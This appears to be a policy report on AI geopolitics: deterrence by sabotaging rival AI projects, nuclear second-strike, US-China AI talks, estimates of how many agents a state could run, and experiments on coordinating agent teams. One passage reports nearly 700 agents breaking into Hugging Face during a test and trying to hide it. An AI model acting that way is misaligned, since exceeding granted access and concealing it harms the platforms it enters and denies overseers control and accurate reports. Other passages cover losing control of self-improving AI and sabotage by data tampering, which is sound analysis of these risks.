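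They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person, designing the next generation of AI without human help. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. If the state running the project lost control of it, every country would be in danger. If the state kept control, it might gain a "strategic monopoly" that would leave even nuclear-armed rivals at its mercy. Other governments would therefore have a reason to stop the project whether or not they expected that state to lose control.

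Rival states would start with espionage to find out what the project was doing, then move to covert sabotage. They might blackmail an employee into altering the training data, for example, or have hackers make chips fail more often, so that the finished model disappointed. If that didn't work, they could openly launch cyberattacks on the cooling systems or nearby power plants, then bomb the data centres, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. A state that expected all this would have little reason to try for a monopoly. Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers are already in this position and only need to recognise it.

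Historical support for this idea is mixed. The three authors recall that Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, and the Soviet Union and China both built the bomb. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists three cases where states used sabotage: the Allies against Nazi Germany's nuclear programme, the United States and Israel against Iran's, and the United States against North Korea's. North Korea has nuclear weapons today. None of the three targets was nearly as strong as the United States or China, so these cases are weak evidence of how a superpower would respond.

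### Whether the threat would work

A rival first has to find out about the project. Hendrycks and colleagues think this is easy, because one undiscovered flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies. Satellite images can also reveal a large data centre, though they don't show whether its chips are answering customers' questions or designing a new model. Hendrycks and colleagues would like governments to allow inspections, perhaps by AI systems that examine the code on site and report only whether the facility is following the rules. They admit that this is speculative. Delay matters because AI could advance a long way before a rival responds. If AI were progressing ten times faster than before, a rival that took three months to notice and respond would face a project that had made two and a half years of progress at the earlier pace.

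It would also have to decide when to act. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish fully autonomous AI research from today's research, in which AI only assists people. But companies are moving gradually from one to the other. In November 2026, METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, says AI cannot yet build its successors without people. Xue Lan, who heads an institute for AI governance at Tsinghua University in Beijing, says self-improvement has already begun in the industry. Governments could likewise disagree about whether a rival had gone too far, and a cautious state could keep a few people involved so that its research never clearly became fully autonomous.

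Hendrycks and colleagues write that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles, and that an underground one would take three to five times as long to build. The total cost of such a project could reach several hundred billion dollars. A physical attack would work well against a single giant site. But suppose a state spread its project over 20 sites, and a rival had a 90 percent chance of disabling each one. The rival would disable 18 on average, which would cripple a training run, but it would have only about a 12 percent chance of disabling all 20. If the state had already finished training, a surviving site could keep running the model while engineers rebuilt the others. Sabotage is therefore better for delaying a model than for taking one away from a state that already has it.

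Sabotage could also start a war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who also co-wrote the paper with Rendall on the dangers of an AI race, grant in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that mutual deterrence would slow both sides down. But they expect AI to improve surveillance and security so much that covert sabotage may no longer work. They think deterrence would become dangerously unstable if cyberattacks stopped working too, because rivals could then threaten only missile strikes.

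*Superintelligence Strategy* contains a partial answer. Hendrycks and colleagues think missile strikes are probably unnecessary and want governments to develop more ways to disable AI projects by cyberattack. They also recommend that governments make clear in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and agree not to fortify them. Their model for such an agreement is the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. Such an agreement would reduce the risk of a misunderstanding, but it conflicts with their proposal that AI companies protect their models from terrorists, because much of the security that keeps out terrorists would also keep out foreign spies and saboteurs.

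Keeping sabotage secret also causes problems, because training runs are unpredictable even when nobody interferes. Hendrycks and colleagues count that unpredictability as useful cover for an attacker, but a government that mistakes sabotage for a software bug won't be deterred by it. A government that expects sabotage may also blame a rival for an ordinary bug.

The threat behind MAIM is also much less reliable than the nuclear deterrence its name evokes. A nuclear power can wait until someone attacks it and then retaliate. Under MAIM, a state would have to attack first, acting on intelligence that might be wrong, and its target might have nuclear weapons. Leaders could reasonably hesitate, and a bold rival could count on that. The threat would still make a bid for dominance riskier, especially one that depended on a few huge sites for several years.

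### What it would take to defeat a nuclear deterrent

The threat of nuclear retaliation might stop a leading state even if nobody sabotaged its AI. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish a strategic monopoly from "subnuclear dominance", in which a state has overwhelming cyberweapons or drones but still can't safely attack a nuclear power. To gain a strategic monopoly, that state would have to remove its rivals' second-strike capability, meaning their ability to retaliate after a surprise attack.

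AI might help a state prevent nuclear retaliation by finding submarines in a "transparent" ocean, tracking mobile missile launchers, or designing defences that shoot down any missiles the victim still fires. It might also break into command systems or feed them false information, so that the victim doesn't know it is under attack or can't order a response. *Superintelligence Strategy* lists most of these as possibilities but doesn't estimate when they might become feasible.

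Even very good technology might not be enough to prevent nuclear retaliation. If an attacker had a 95 percent chance of destroying each of a country's four missile submarines at sea and a 99 percent chance of destroying each of its 100 mobile launchers, it would have only about a 30 percent chance of destroying them all. If one submarine survived and fired 16 missiles, a defence with a 90 percent chance of stopping each missile would have only a 19 percent chance of stopping all of them.

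This calculation assumes that each success is independent, but AI could make that assumption wrong. An attacker might disable every launcher at once through a single flaw in a command network, though one good decoy might also protect them all. Attacks on command systems therefore look more worrying than a slow improvement in finding submarines. But they are hard to rely on, because the attacker can't rehearse against the real network and might lose several cities if the attack failed.

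The judgements published in 2025 and 2026 differ mainly over countermeasures. Fearon thinks these could work even against superintelligence. Other analysts cited by Rendall and colleagues expect spies to steal any breakthrough before it gives one country a lasting advantage. Both arguments seem strong if rivals have a few years to adapt, but weaker if the leader makes decades' worth of technological progress in that time.

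Even a secure nuclear deterrent has limits. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, so most countries would have to depend on an ally's. A deterrent also does little to stop the leading state from outgrowing everyone else, or from using cyberattacks and economic pressure that no government would answer with nuclear weapons. It makes conquering another great power the hardest part of any route to dominance, but a state might influence most of humanity without conquering one.

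### The case for a democratic lead

Unlike Hendrycks and colleagues, who want to prevent anyone from winning, Amodei wants democracies to be ahead. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he proposed that a coalition of democracies secure the AI supply chain, develop the technology quickly, and limit its adversaries' access to chips. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and would offer a share of the benefits to countries that supported it. As more countries joined, its remaining adversaries would eventually do better to accept the same offer than to keep competing.

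The argument that democracies should lead depends on what would happen if they held back. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that not building AI would either deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. He compares the side that falls behind to swordsmen facing Marines. If one country is going to be that far ahead, it seems better for that country to have elections, independent courts and a free press. A lead could also leave time for caution. A coalition two years ahead could spend one of those years on safety and still be in front, whereas a state level with its rivals would have to persuade them to slow down too.

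The United States might never get that far ahead, though. Rendall and colleagues point out that at most one side can win a race to superintelligence, and that it might not be the United States. They also judge that China does not yet seem determined to race. An American rush could help provoke China into doing so.

Racing would also make governments accept risks that they would normally refuse. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that before the first atomic test, some scientists feared the bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance of that. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that officials in an AI race might tolerate a chance of losing control of 10 percent or more. If two states each took an independent 10 percent risk, the chance that at least one would lose control would be 19 percent.

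A coalition strong enough to be safe from all its adversaries would also be strong enough to coerce them, and its promise to share the benefits would be hardest to enforce once it no longer needed their consent. A rival that foresaw this might prefer sabotage or war while it still had a chance. The coalition could make its promise more believable by handing over chips, factories or copies of its models in advance, but any of these would shrink its lead. Countries with little hope of leading would probably find the offer more attractive than China would.

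The plan also relies on the restraint of the leading democracy, and Amodei himself ranks democracies with strong AI second among the actors that worry him. The leader's coalition allies might help restrain it if they controlled something essential, such as chipmaking machines, and were willing to withhold it. They would have much less influence if the leader no longer needed what they supplied.

### How Chinese officials and scholars respond

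The Chinese government rejects the idea of rival camps. *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), an editorial in the state newspaper China Daily, argues that cooperation should come first and competition should have limits. It accuses Washington of contradicting itself by calling for cooperation on AI while restricting high-tech exports to China. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping called on both countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control when he met Donald Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November.

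Some prominent Chinese scholars also want safety rules but oppose a general slowdown. In *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*, the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber reported on a forum in Hong Kong in early December. Gao Wen, a member of China's national AI advisory committee, said there that development mattered most, but he would restrict systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, recommended safety standards and compulsory incident reports like those in civil aviation. He didn't want influential people with their own interests to set the pace.

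These positions may reflect a sincere concern about safety, but they also suit China as the country in second place. Looser export controls would help it catch up, while an equal slowdown on both sides could preserve the American lead. American companies that call for a slowdown would benefit from keeping that lead, so each side can see the other's safety proposal as an attempt to win.

### Attempts to slow down together

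Hendrycks and colleagues dismissed a voluntary moratorium in 2025. They argued that armies want the capabilities that would trigger a pause, and that without inspections each side would assume the other was cheating. Even so, the heads of two leading companies have since called for a slower pace.

The public letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July 2026, and Amodei's essay followed in September. Amodei wrote that he had become convinced over the previous few months that risk prevention needed time to catch up with AI's capabilities. He proposed independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies, and cooperation between countries. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he agreed about the need to pace development.

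On 30 November, Amodei said Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make future models more capable. He recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days but adopted the shorter one as an experiment. Anthropic also moved the start of its next model's main training from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Smaller research runs continued, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

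In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers a wait of 14 days per AI generation hopelessly short. He optimistically assumes that AI would need six more generations to become dangerous once it began to improve itself. Six 14-day waits would add at most 84 days. Waits of 60 to 90 days would add about 12 to 18 months, though less in practice because researchers could keep working with older models.

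Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published a different proposal on the same day. They want to limit how far AI can surpass human intelligence, and society could raise the limit as safety methods improved. This would address the danger more directly than a waiting period, but regulators would need an agreed way to measure intelligence beyond their own. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, OpenAI also wants common standards so that cautious companies don't lose out to faster ones. Amodei wants to put his principles into American law, which would solve part of the problem between American companies but wouldn't bind a foreign government.

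The United States and China have also begun talking about AI. Their delegations discussed it during trade talks in September, and on 25 September the White House announced a regular dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. In statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), Washington called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and Beijing called it the "AI Dialogue". The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, later said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

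The incident channel could reduce one danger of deterrence by sabotage. In July, nearly 700 agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test and tried to hide what they had done. If agents did that to a data centre in another country, its government could easily mistake the accident for an attack. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests that unauthorised access by an AI agent would be a likely reason to use the channel. But both governments would first have to make companies report such incidents, and then agree on which ones to disclose. The channel also would not settle which AI projects each side would tolerate.

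Bessent said that Trump and Xi also agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. Neither government has explained what would count as taking part or how anyone would check. Xi had already agreed with Joe Biden in 2024 that people should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so the new understanding is broader but vaguer.

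Competition continued alongside the talks. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips, and China objected. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported promises of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. The two governments then scheduled the next round of their AI dialogue for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. By 4 December, there was no sign of a public account of that meeting or of any results.

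## How many AI agents a state could run

The number of agents a data centre can run at once depends mainly on its electricity supply and on how much computing each agent needs. A rough formula makes it possible to check claims such as Amodei's 50 million geniuses:

N = (P / p) × (t / r)

P is the power available for computing equipment, and p is the power one chip needs, including its share of the server around it. AI models read and write text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. A chip produces t tokens per second, and one working agent uses r. The first bracket is the number of chips, and the second is the number of agents each chip can run.

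In September 2026, Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, had the largest power capacity on a list kept by the research institute Epoch AI, at about 946 megawatts. By November, the site Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle had passed it with 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average.

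If each chip at Colossus 2 needs 1.5 kilowatts, the site could power about 630,000 chips. If each chip produces 1,000 tokens a second and a working agent uses 50, each chip could run 20 agents, for a total of 12.6 million. The agents could work all 168 hours of the week, 4.2 times a forty-hour week, so they would match about 53 million full-time workers in hours alone.

Changing any one of the four values tenfold changes the answer tenfold, to 1.3 million or 126 million agents. But some of the values are much better known than others. Epoch's power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80 percent of the time, while a guess at the number of agents per chip can easily be wrong by more than a factor of ten.

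### Replacing the guesses

Epoch AI measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents, which *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* defines as the peak performance of a single H100, an older NVIDIA chip. Epoch AI (2026) expects the finished Colossus 2 to have 1.824 million H100-equivalents and use 1,531 megawatts, or 0.84 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. NVIDIA's newer GB300 has roughly two and a half times the peak speed of an H100, so at that rate it would need about 2.1 kilowatts. Colossus 2's current 946 megawatts could therefore power about 450,000 GB300s.

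The best public evidence on how many agents a chip can run comes from *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models and hardware. The company replayed recorded sessions in which agents had fixed problems in public software, with pauses to simulate tool use, and measured the largest number of agents each system could serve at an acceptable speed. The agents ran on DeepSeek V4 Pro, an efficient open-weight model. According to NVIDIA, a GB300 could serve 57.5 agents at 30 tokens per second each, while the older H200 could serve only 1.4.

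That is a 41-fold difference between two generations of chip, but some of it may come from tuning, because NVIDIA configured the GB300 for the test while Artificial Analysis configured the H200. Epoch's index gives the GB300 only eight times the H200's capacity. The index assumes that each agent holds 262,000 tokens of earlier work in memory, while the average in the test was about 27,000. Even the eightfold figure may be too high. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that a GB300 managed about half the predicted output when Epoch checked its index with a real model.

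Two mistakes could make the count too high. The first is relying on a figure NVIDIA also gives, 61,400 agents per megawatt, which would put 58 million agents at Colossus 2. It covers only the power that the chips and their memory use, and leaves out the rest of the server and the network. The second is counting tokens that agents didn't write. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, more than 85 percent of agents' tokens are text that the model has already processed, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*. Dividing all those tokens by the rate at which an agent writes would give at least six times too many agents.

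The most capable models need far more computing per agent than DeepSeek V4 Pro. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many agents could run on the AI chips produced from 2025 through 2027. Its chip count is based on the supply of high-bandwidth memory, which limits production. This hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents at once with DeepSeek V4 Pro. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, it could run 33 to 171 million with today's best models, which is 11 to 58 times fewer. If a GB300 can serve 57.5 agents on DeepSeek's model, then by the same ratio it can serve roughly one to five on a top model.

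The table applies these values to Colossus 2, as if the whole site had one kind of chip. For the H200, it keeps the illustrative 1.5 kilowatts.

| Chip and model | Power per chip | Agents per chip | Agents at once | Forty-hour workers, by hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative values | 1.5 kW | 20 | 12.6 million | 53 million |
| H200, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.5 kW | 1.4 | 0.9 million | 3.7 million |
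| GB300, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.1 kW | 57.5 | 26 million | 109 million |
| GB300, a top model | 2.1 kW | 1 to 5 | 0.5 to 2.3 million | 1.9 to 9.5 million |

All four rows assume that the site uses its full power supply to run agents. In practice, companies also use their chips to train new models, and a site can run below capacity.

For comparison, the American federal government employs a little over 2 million civilians and has about 1.3 million troops on active duty. China's armed forces have about 2 million, and the British civil service has just over half a million people. Measured only by hours worked, a single site running a top model could roughly match the federal civilian workforce at the low end of the range and supply more than four times as many hours at the high end. A large state could therefore realistically run millions of agents today, but it would need many such sites to run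 tens of millions of the best ones.

These figures will soon be out of date. According to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times. If agent capacity keeps growing at that pace, it will increase tenfold in about 18 months. Epoch expects growth to slow, partly because NVIDIA's next platform improves on the GB300 by much less than the GB300 improved on the H200. Even at 3.3 times a year, a tenfold increase would take less than two years, so an estimate that is ten times too high today could be about right by the end of 2028.

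### Earlier estimates

Estimates of how many AI systems could run at once, published over several years, differ enormously, partly because they measure different things. *Counting AGIs* quotes an early calculation that OpenAI could run about 300,000 copies of GPT-4 in parallel, each producing ten words a second. In 2022, Holden Karnofsky argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year. His number was so large because he expected training to take an immense amount of computing power, all of which the developer could then use to run copies. Nobody had built a human-level system, so he had to guess how much computing power it would take to train and run one.

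*How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025) estimates from OpenAI's hardware that the company could deploy tens of millions of digital workers, but only on the narrow set of tasks that AI could already do. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company will use 6 percent of its computing power to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person. Measured by speed of thought, this is equivalent to 50 million people.

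In March 2026, the personal blog 01.me was more cautious about the present. Its post *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* considered only agents that can work a forty-hour week by themselves, and said the world's chips could probably support far fewer of them than readers expect, though the number was growing fast. If any agent on a top model counts, the total was probably still in the millions. The world had just over 15 million H100-equivalents in January, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. That is the peak performance of about 6 million GB300s, which could run 6 to 30 million agents on a top model at one to five agents each. Much of the hardware was older and worse at running agents, so the true number was probably toward the low end or below it.

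### Why an agent is not a worker

Li and Bye warn that their comparison of AI agents with employees counts only hours worked. An employee who fails at half of her assignments still works forty hours a week, but her employer gets much less from those hours.

Current agents often fail on long tasks. The early version of Claude Mythos Preview that METR tested could complete software tasks that take a person 16 hours or more, but only half the time. If an agent with a 50 percent success rate on 16-hour tasks were equally likely to go wrong in every hour of work, it would succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 5 hours and 99 percent of the time on tasks of 14 minutes. Real agents may do worse on shorter tasks. In METR's original 2025 study, the tasks that models completed 80 percent of the time were about a fifth as long as those they completed half the time. The same ratio here would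 mean an 80 percent success rate on tasks of about 3 hours.

METR also cautions that these times don't mean AI can do any job of the same length. Its tasks are mostly self-contained software problems that a program can grade. Handling a tax dispute or a procurement contract depends on files, colleagues and unwritten rules that the tests leave out, and an official's mistakes may take years to discover.

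Ordinary office work has proved harder for AI models than benchmarks suggest. In November 2026, Kelly Hong of Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from the institute's own work. The six included Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest scorers on Epoch's general index of AI capability, but none met Epoch's standard for an employee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A research institute may well expect more of its staff than a licensing office does, so agents could be good enough for much government work before they meet that standard.

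Checking the work also takes staff. Let W be the number of workers that the agents match by hours, q the share of their tasks that come out right, and c the time a person spends checking a task, as a share of the time it would take to do it by hand. If agents work at human speed and the checkers catch every error, then

net gain in workers = W × (q − c)

The high estimate for Colossus 2 running a top model is equivalent to 9.5 million workers, measured by hours worked. If half of the tasks come out right and checking takes a tenth as long as doing the work, the government needs 950,000 checkers and gains the equivalent of 3.8 million workers on net. If checking takes half as long, the government gains nothing. Checking is quick for a computer program that either runs or crashes, but slow for an intelligence assessment, where the checker may have to read all the same sources.

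The formula can also understate how much agents do, because they often work much faster than people. If they did every task five times as fast, the same agents would do the work of 47 million people. But checking a tenth of that would take 4.7 million people, more than twice the federal civilian workforce. A government in a hurry would have to accept work no person had checked, or let agents check one another.

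Much of what states do is physical. Agents can plan a patrol route or a vaccination campaign, but soldiers and nurses still have to carry it out unless the state has robots that can. Even desk work can't always be divided neatly among a million workers. Phil Trammell of Epoch AI argues that the difficulty of splitting up work and combining the results could limit the progress of millions of automated researchers.

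The number of agents a state can run is a poor measure of its capacity. The measure works best for self-contained tasks whose results a machine can check, such as searching software for security flaws, where failed attempts matter little unless they alert the defender.

### How much of it a government could command

Companies own most of the chips. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held about 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that companies' share of the performance of the AI supercomputers it tracked rose from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025, leaving at most a fifth for governments, universities and joint projects. The paper's data covered only 10 to 20 percent of world capacity, so the true public share could be quite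 different. El Capitan, the American government supercomputer that became the world's fastest in 2024, draws about 30 megawatts, 3 percent of what Colossus 2 can draw.

One company often owns the chips that another uses. SpaceX's AI division owns the Colossus 1 site, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic as its user. Anthropic was also due to start using Colossus 2 in June 2026. To take over agents at such a site, a government might need one company to keep the machines running and another to supply the model.

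A state could also pay to use AI agents. Li and Bye calculate that if a fifth of the chips produced through 2027 served customers at current prices, they would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. Those chips could run about 7 to 34 million agents, a fifth of Li and Bye's total of 33 to 171 million, so running one top agent nonstop for a year would cost between $75,000 and $800,000. A million of them would cost at least $75 billion, and at the high end nearly as much as the American defence budget. A government would presumably negotiate a discount, and prices are falling. Epoch estimates that the price of a given level of AI performance has dropped by about 47 percent a quarter since 2023. For now, though, money may limit a state's use of the best agents as much as chips do.

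In an emergency, the American government could get computing time ahead of other customers. The Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress has to renew periodically, lets a president allocate materials, services and facilities and require companies to fill defence orders before others. These powers suit computing time fairly well, but it is much less clear that the law would let a president take a company's models or make its engineers retrain them. When Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills in 1952 to keep a strike from interrupting production during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress. Congress could grant that authority in a war, but a president who wanted to use a company's chips against Congress would have to take them illegally.

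China's government has less computing capacity to command but probably faces fewer obstacles to commanding it. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has only 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* puts Horinger at 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts, so it uses about two and a half times as much power as Colossus 2 for the same computing capacity. The state owns China's three main telecom operators, which run large data centres, while companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance are private. A 2010 law on defence mobilisation lets the government requisition civilian facilities and equipment once it has declared mobilisation, and the 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations to assist intelligence work even in peacetime.

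A government's share of its country's computing capacity could matter more than the national total. Pilz and colleagues estimated that the United States had about 75 percent of the capacity they tracked and China about 15 percent. If, for illustration, the American government used 5 percent of its country's capacity and the Chinese government used half of its country's, the Chinese government would have twice as much computing capacity. Based on Li and Bye's range for top models, the American government could then run 1.2 to 6.4 million agents and the Chinese government 2.5 to 13 million. This calculation assumes that Chinese chips run agents as well as their peak speed suggests and that both governments have equally efficient models.

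In the Gulf, the owners of the data centres are often close to the rulers. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns the AI company Humain, and the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates chairs G42, which is building a campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. But the chips come from American companies under export licences, and American firms are to use much of the campus. A Gulf government that seized it would get the machines but struggle to replace them. It would also need a model, but it could use an open-weight one. The campus's planned capacity is more than five times that of Colossus 2 today, so it could run well over 100 million agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, though they would be weaker than agents running on the best American models.

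### What would settle the question

AI companies know how many agents each chip can run on their best models, but they treat this as a trade secret. Publishing it would narrow the range of estimates for how many agents Colossus 2 could run far more than a better estimate of its power supply would. Governments could also disclose how many chip-hours they own, rent and have the right to claim in an emergency. Contract values are a poor substitute, because the same payment can buy a few top agents or many cheap ones.

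Turning a count of agents into a count of workers would take an experiment. A government could randomly assign similar cases to ordinary teams and to teams with agents, then compare how many decisions per hour of staff time survived an independent review or an appeal. If checking the agents' work used up most of the gain, even 10 million agents would add little to what the state could do. If agents were right nearly every time and needed almost no checking, 5 percent of American capacity would add the equivalent of 5 to 27 million officials.

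## Whether many agents can be made to serve one purpose

A tax office with 100,000 agents could give each one its own stack of returns. The agents wouldn't need to communicate, and the office would get through nearly 100,000 times as many returns as it would with one agent. Planning a military campaign can't be divided this way, because the number of trucks depends on the route, the route depends on where the enemy is, and a change to one part of the plan can spoil the others. For work like this, someone has to organise the agents and make sure they pursue the leaders' aim.

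### Ways to organise a team

Most experiments compare four arrangements. Independent agents each attempt the task, and a program collects their results. A central coordinator, itself an AI agent, divides the task among other agents, then checks and merges their results. Agents can also consult one another as equals until they agree. In a hybrid team, a coordinator directs the workers, who can also consult one another.

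Agents that work independently need no channels between them, and a coordinator needs one channel to each worker. If n agents all consult one another, they need n(n − 1)/2 channels, which is 45 for ten agents and about 5 billion for 100,000. That rules out having 100,000 agents all consult one another, and a single coordinator could hardly read 100,000 reports. A government would have to organize the agents in layers, as armies and ministries do. If each coordinator directs ten others, 100,000 workers need 11,111 coordinators, and an order from the top is passed on five times before it reaches a worker. These handovers are more worrying than the roughly 11% increase in the number of agents, because the order could be garbled each time.

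### What the experiments found

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared these arrangements by testing nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, in 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement. Every combination had the same instructions, tools and total computing budget, so a team had to share the computation a single agent could use alone. The table gives averages. A turn is one round of reasoning and response.

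| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Turns per task | Messages per task | Error spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 11.4 | 0 | 17.2 |
| Coordinator | 46.3% | 27.7 | about 11 | 4.4 |
| Consulting | 47.7% | 26.1 | about 11 | 7.8 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 | about 11 | 5.1 |

The last column estimates, from the agents' logs, how much extra work their coordination failures caused relative to a single agent. Independent teams failed at 63 percent of tasks and single agents at 53 percent, so a value of 17.2 doesn't mean 17 times as many wrong answers.

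Independent teams did worst because nobody compared their results, so one agent's mistake went straight into the final answer. Coordinators caught some mistakes before merging the parts, especially when an agent had forgotten something it needed from earlier in the task. That error occurred at a rate of 8.3 percent with a coordinator, compared with 15.8 to 25.2 percent for single agents. Misread messages and clashing assignments occurred at a rate of 12.4 percent in hybrid teams and 1.8 percent in teams that had just a coordinator.

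On average, teams did no better than a single agent with the same budget, but the results varied greatly between tasks. In the next table, +81% means the success rate rose from 35 to 63 percent.

| Task | Single agent's success | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% (coordinator) | +57% (independent) |
| Web research | 32% | +9% (consulting) | −35% (independent) |
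| System administration | 34% | +2% (independent) | −19% (coordinator) |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% (consulting) | −11% (independent) |
| Fixing software bugs | 52% | −2% (hybrid) | −15% (independent) |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 57% | −39% (hybrid) | −70% (independent) |

Financial analysis gained so much because it divides well. One agent could study the news, another the company's filings and a third its operations before the coordinator combined their findings. Crafting an item in a video game, by contrast, is a short chain of steps. In one example, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the materials and made the item in three turns. A team assigned separate agents to research the recipe, check the inventory and craft the item. Only the crafting was necessary, and the team wasted much of its budget on messages.

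Kim and colleagues also found that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds about 45 percent of the time. They consider this their most robust result, but the term for it in their statistical model is no longer significant when they account for the data coming from only six sets of tasks. If the threshold is real, better models will make teams less useful for today's tasks, though teams may then be able to do harder tasks.

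Larger teams also talk more. In these experiments, the number of turns T followed

T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

where n is the number of agents, so doubling a team roughly triples its turns. The formula predicts 157 turns for a team of ten. That is an extrapolation, since the largest team tested had nine agents. One older Google model did best with seven and then got worse.

*Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of up to 100 agents. Each agent received part of the data for a puzzle, such as sorting a long list, and the agents decided what to tell one another. Three open-weight models tried 30 puzzles in 1,620 runs. The strongest, DeepSeek-V3.1, succeeded 61 percent of the time in teams of two and 18 percent in teams of 100. On simple puzzles, such as finding the largest number, teams of 100 still succeeded 41 percent of the time. On puzzles where every agent might need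 every other agent's data, the success rate fell to zero for teams of 50 or more.

The agents usually exchanged information in a sensible pattern but then used it badly. Many answered before hearing from enough of the others. In one run, 100 agents had to calculate a single number from all their data; 86 agreed on an answer, and the other 14 submitted eleven different ones. Sometimes one agent became the leader without being told to. This worked on the simple tasks, but on the hardest ones the leader had more data than it could handle.

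The decline looks worse than it is, because the amount of data grew with the team. Even a single agent with all the data struggled as the data grew. On the hardest puzzles, one model's success when working alone fell from 80 percent with the smallest data set to 10 percent with the largest. Liu and colleagues also required every agent to produce the complete answer, though most organisations need only one copy, and they didn't test layers of coordinators. Their results are good evidence against putting 100 agents together without planning how they will work together, but much weaker evidence against a well-designed hierarchy.

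Other experiments also found costs that grow with team size. When *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) doubled teams from 10 to 20 agents, most models finished more tasks in total, but much less efficiently. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 99.8 to 73.2 percent on the paper's efficiency measure, and OpenAI's o3-mini from 95.4 to 46.8. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), teams that built web applications used the least text per agent with about eight members. (The title refers to Fred Brooks's 1975 book, which warned that adding people to a late software project makes it later.)

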